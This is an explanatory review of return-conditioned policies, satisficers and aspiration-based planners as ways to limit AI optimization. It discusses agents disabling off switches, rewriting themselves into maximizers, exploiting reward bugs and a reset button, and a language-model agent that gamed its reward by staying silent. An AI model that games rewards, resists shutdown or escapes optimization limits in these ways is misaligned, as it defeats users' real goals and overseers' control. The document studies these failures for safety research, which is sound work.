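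A return-conditioned policy asked for a moderate return has no incentive to exceed it. If the target is 50 points, the policy imitates what people did in recordings that ended with 50 points, including whatever they did once they had enough. The recordings also reflect things people care about that the reward omits. If nobody in them tampered with the score or resisted being switched off, the policy is unlikely to start doing so. Because it learns from recordings without acting, it also can't cause accidents by experimenting.

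A policy made safe in this way can't do much better than the people it imitates, and they must be able to demonstrate a safe way of doing the task. Marks thinks this is realistic for tending a kitchen but doubtful for managing a power grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment of conservative optimization in general. It predicts a large loss of performance, because such methods restrict all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part.

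Marks calls the safety arguments suggestive and adds several caveats, one of which is that unfamiliar inputs may lead to unfamiliar behaviour. Language models are somewhat reassuring on this point, since they tend to continue with normal-looking text even after a nonsensical prompt. Unfamiliar target returns seem less reassuring, since the small network in Nguyen and colleagues' tests performed poorly when given them.

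Harmful behaviour may also resemble normal behaviour. A misleading report can differ from an honest one by only a few words, so a very small change in a policy's action probabilities could make it mislead people.

If the policy retrains on its own episodes, harmful behaviour can gradually become normal. A fixed moderate target protects against bugs that give a much higher return than the user requested.

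But some bugs let the agent set its own score. Suppose one recorded episode in 10,000 uses such a bug to score exactly the 50 points requested. Ordinary play depends on chance and scores exactly 50 in only 2% of episodes. A perfect learner then multiplies the odds of using the bug by 50. If each round of training uses only the latest episodes, and ordinary play still scores exactly 50 in 2% of them, the share of episodes that use the bug rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, then 20%, then 93%.

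Accepting any return from 40 to 60 would slow this down a lot. If ordinary play produced a return in that range half the time, each round would only double the odds.

### Exactly, at least, or on average

A user who asks for 10 points might want exactly 10, at least 10, or 10 on average. An ordinary return-conditioned policy targets exactly 10. Which of these the user wants matters once random events have affected the score.

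Suppose an episode begins with a random event that either adds 12 points or subtracts 2, with equal probability. The agent can then collect 0 to 20 more points. The table shows what an agent with perfect control would do.

| Instruction | After gaining 12 | After losing 2 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | Collects 0, ends with 12 | Collects 12, ends with 10 | 11 |
| At least 10 | Collects 0 to 20, ends with 12 to 32 | Collects 12 to 20, ends with 10 to 18 | 11 to 25 |
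| 10 on average | Collects 5, ends with 17 | Collects 5, ends with 3 | 10 |

An agent that aims for a return of exactly 10 stops after the windfall, as a user would hope, but works harder after the loss. That extra effort can be dangerous. In the safety lock example, it led the policy far from its training behaviour.

The agent that targets an average of 10 collects the same amount in both cases. It doesn't take unusual actions after bad luck, but it keeps collecting when it already has more than enough. It could also average 10 by collecting nothing after the windfall and 10 after the loss, finishing with 12 or 8 points respectively. The instruction doesn't specify which pattern the user prefers.

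"At least 10" allows the agent to collect everything it can. Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents do with this freedom. Their commands ask for less than, exactly or more than a given return within a given number of steps. To create training examples, the program pairs random episodes. If one returned 3 and the other 5, the second shows how to get more than 3. (As printed, their formula has the network predict the first episode's action, which couldn't teach the relation, so this is probably a slip.)

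The first test used a slot machine with six arms, where arm 1 always gives 1 point, arm 2 gives 2, and so on. Agents told to get exactly 3 mostly chose arm 3, and agents told to get less than 3 mostly chose arm 2. Agents told to get more than a given number mostly chose arm 6, whatever the number was.

The second test was CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Asking for "more than" a target brought returns only slightly above it for most targets, while asking for "less than" a target brought returns far below it. Asking for "exactly" a target brought roughly that return, with some shortfall at high targets.

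Ashley and colleagues suspect that the training data explain the difference. The CartPole agent kept all its episodes in memory, whereas the slot-machine agent kept only its last 100. Because the slot-machine agent was repeatedly asked for higher returns, its memory filled up with high-return episodes.

The same command can therefore produce a satisficer or something close to a maximizer. If the memory contains equal numbers of pulls of all six arms, a perfect learner asked for more than 2 chooses arms 3 to 6 equally often, which is quantilization with $q = 2/3$. If almost all the remembered pulls are of arm 6, it almost always chooses arm 6.

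### Planners that meet an expected target

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, has developed aspiration-based planners for the instruction "10 on average". They use a model of the environment to make the expected return equal the requested value.

The planner first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy could get. In the example above, the random event is worth 5 points on average and the agent can add 0 to 20, so the range is 5 to 25. The target of 10 lies a quarter of the way up. After the random event, the planner sets a new target a quarter of the way up the new range. After the windfall, the range is 12 to 32, so the new target is 17. After the loss, the range is −2 to 18, so the new target is 3. The average of 17 and 3 is 10, the original target.

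This works at every step of any episode. Let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ and $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the lowest and highest expected totals after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V_{\min}(s')$ and $V_{\max}(s')$ be the same limits from the next state. If the target for this action is $e$, its relative position is

$$\lambda = \frac{e - Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)}.$$

The planner keeps $\lambda$ fixed while chance determines the reward $r$ and the next state. Because averages are linear,

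$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + V_{\min}(s') + \lambda\,(V_{\max}(s') - V_{\min}(s'))\big] = Q_{\min}(s,a) + \lambda\,\big(Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)\big) = e.$$

Repeating the argument backwards from the end of the episode shows that the expected total return equals the target if the model is correct and the target lies within the initial range.

Sometimes no single action fits the target, and the planner has to randomize between two. SatisfIA's example is a shopper who wants 2.5 apples on average. Staying at home brings none, and walking to the market brings 3 or 6. The shopper can walk with probability 5/6 and buy 3. Public transport has a two-in-three chance of reaching the market before it closes, so it allows any average from 2 to 4. The shopper could use it every time and aim for an average of 3.75 apples when they arrive before closing.

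Asking only for an expected value does not rule out extreme outcomes. If the task is to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature, an agent could get the average right by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's planner avoids this by choosing intermediate actions where it can. Many plans usually meet the same target, so safety criteria can also be used to choose among them.

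*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities and to ranges of acceptable values. For example, a shopper might have to buy 10 pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, on average. The planner could favour actions that keep the total predictable or resemble a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid states from which a malfunctioning agent could throw the environment into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against fully minimizing any of these measures, because they want to avoid extreme optimization. They propose using the measures only to make some actions more likely than others, but they don't test whether this prevents harm.

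The decision transformer is described as having the same goal, an expected return equal to the target, and SatisfIA calls it the closest existing design. But it has no comparable guarantee. In the gambling game, a return-conditioned policy asked for 1 point sometimes gambles, while a planner that knows the odds would take the safe action every time.

But the planner has to know the probabilities. A shopper who expects public transport to reach the market two times out of three averages 1.9 apples instead of 2.5 if it gets there only half the time. Dima and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe them fully and that no state recurs. SatisfIA requires people to write the decision rule by hand instead of letting the agent learn it in training, so the agent cannot be a single transformer.

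A return-conditioned policy needs only recordings of people to train on, and it learns human habits from them. Unless its designers add a default policy, a planner has no such habits and may meet its target in a way no person would.

An agent could also learn the limits $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ from experience. Dima and colleagues report encouraging preliminary results for a single quantity, but in tests of aspiration-based Q-learning, the agents did well on slot machines and poorly on more complex tasks. Rescaling a target requires accurate values, while ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the best action first. Subtracting each reward from the target, as return-conditioned policies do, was more stable than rescaling but doesn't guarantee the right average.

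### When a satisficer turns into a maximizer

An agent that chooses among plans may find that the easiest way to get enough of some quantity is to build a maximizer. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a maximizer gets at least as much of the quantity, on average, as a satisficer would, so an agent that can rewrite itself could meet its standard by becoming a maximizer, without working out a strategy of its own.

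A comment on the post describes a game show contestant who accepts any option with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips, and who can meet that standard only by rewriting herself. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can accept 9 or turn them down and receive 10. She knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expected prize to 9.

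Another comment suggests an upper limit. An agent that wants between 8 and 11 paperclips has a good reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would make more than 11. Asking for an exact return or a range therefore has an advantage over asking for at least a given return.

An upper limit still allows some extreme plans. An agent that wants to be as certain as possible of having the right number may obsessively count the paperclips it already has, as Armstrong notes of agents with capped utility. But a planner that only has to get the average right gains nothing from extra certainty.

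Armstrong's argument is weaker against a plain return-conditioned policy, because such a policy doesn't compare plans. It would build a maximizer only if the people it imitates did something similar, or if the network generalized to doing so. Marks mentions that this could happen if a network imitates people by planning a few steps ahead in an internal model of the world. Policies that choose actions with a critic do compare options, and some of them maximize when they can't reach the target.

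### Harm that perfect control would not prevent

Luck, missing data, ignored targets and unfamiliar target returns can all make a policy miss the return it is asked for. Even a policy that always achieved that return could do harm in the process.

Harmful ways of reaching a modest target may be common. An agent that needs only 50 points could still have a reason to disable its off switch, because being switched off early would leave it with fewer. A planner that picks at random from the plans that yield 50 points is safe only if few of them are harmful, which is a reason to give planners explicit safety criteria. For a return-conditioned policy, the number of harmful plans matters less than how often people used them in training episodes with the requested return.

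*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that conditioning a generative model makes it more dangerous to the same extent that it makes it more powerful. This is a serious objection to high targets, but a moderate target is no higher than what the demonstrators usually achieved, so conditioning on it adds little power or danger.

The reward may also be a poor measure of what the user wants. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect reward first raises the true objective and then lowers it. This supports stopping early, but the user has to know where to stop. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true objective may start to decline while the measured reward is still rising, so the user can't find the turning point from the reward alone.

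Researchers who fine-tune language models have tried several ways to limit the reward:

- **A ceiling.** In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower maximum reward substantially reduced exploitation of the reward.
- **A measured turning point.** *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a comparison method that trains models to maximize the reward and checks them against a more trusted score. The method then uses the most cautious estimate of where that score starts to fall as its limit. This requires a trusted score.
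- **The level of human examples.** *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains models to match the reward of human demonstrations instead of exceeding it. This reduced over-optimization, and the models did about as well as carefully tuned alternatives.

Of these approaches, matching the reward of human examples is the closest to asking for a moderate return. But they all use conventional reinforcement learning, so they support the idea of a limited reward rather than return-conditioned policies in particular.

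Even a limited reward can lead agents away from the intended task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received one reward for reaching the goal and another for relieving artificial needs, such as the need to explore. The reward for relief was capped at a total of 0.75 per episode. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without a shortcut, but in only 2 of 80 when they could also press a button that reset their needs.

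Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found a way to solve each one that earned more than 0.75. A policy that maximized reward would therefore not have given up on the task, so the failure came from the learning algorithm. In a further test with a penalty of 0.1 points per press, every run succeeded again.

In this environment, a return-conditioned policy could fail for a different reason, and asking it for a return of 0.75 is riskier than asking for 1.2. An agent can earn exactly 0.75 by only pressing the button, so a policy asked for that return might imitate episodes in which the agent never tried to reach the goal. Only episodes that solved the task could match a request for 1.2.

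Marks proposed experiments to test directly whether return-conditioned policies exploit their reward. One uses a small simulated garden where the agent should water tomatoes but can put a bucket over its head so that they all appear watered. Another would check whether the agent discovers a known bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. No published study appears to have run these tests or measured how often a return-conditioned policy exploits its reward at moderate targets. The nearest evidence comes from the simulated medical treatment by Pei and colleagues, where harmful events fell further at the lower of two targets, but that test wasn't designed to detect such exploitation.

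### When the imitator is not like the people it imitates

The case for moderate targets assumes that a policy close to a model trained to imitate the recorded people is also close to those people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be false. With too little data to rule an action out, the model may treat it as unlikely when people may never do it, so a policy can take that action and still be close to the model.

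Their theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and favours those with short descriptions. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts nearly reward-maximizing behaviour. No recording made before the event can distinguish the two. If the switch to reward-maximizing predictions takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator must give the second hypothesis a probability of roughly one in a million.

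An agent trained to maximize reward can exploit this. Suppose its training penalizes KL divergence from the imitator. Switching to maximizing reward adds about 20 bits to the divergence once, and the agent can then keep maximizing indefinitely. More recordings hardly help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent started from Mixtral's predictions and had a fixed limit on its total KL divergence from them over the whole conversation.

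With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which scored 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the original Mixtral also predicted more silence. A second language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching better 89% of the time, and 85% of the time even with a budget of 10 nats.

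These agents maximized their reward, but silence is also a reliable way to get a moderate reward. A return-conditioned version of Mixtral could therefore also stay silent, though within a stricter limit. If a tenth of Mixtral's own conversations had the requested return, conditioning on that return could make silent conversations at most ten times as common, apart from chance variation. By comparison, a KL budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations to occur every time.

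The stricter limit is still relative to the imitator. If Mixtral falls silent a hundred times as often as real teachers do, the policy could do so a thousand times as often. Correcting this would require better imitation. Perfect control of the return wouldn't help, because a silent teacher may achieve exactly the return the user requested.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and gives the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If people would never take an action and the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes it either. The probability of asking for help shrinks towards zero over time. But computing this imitator exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test.
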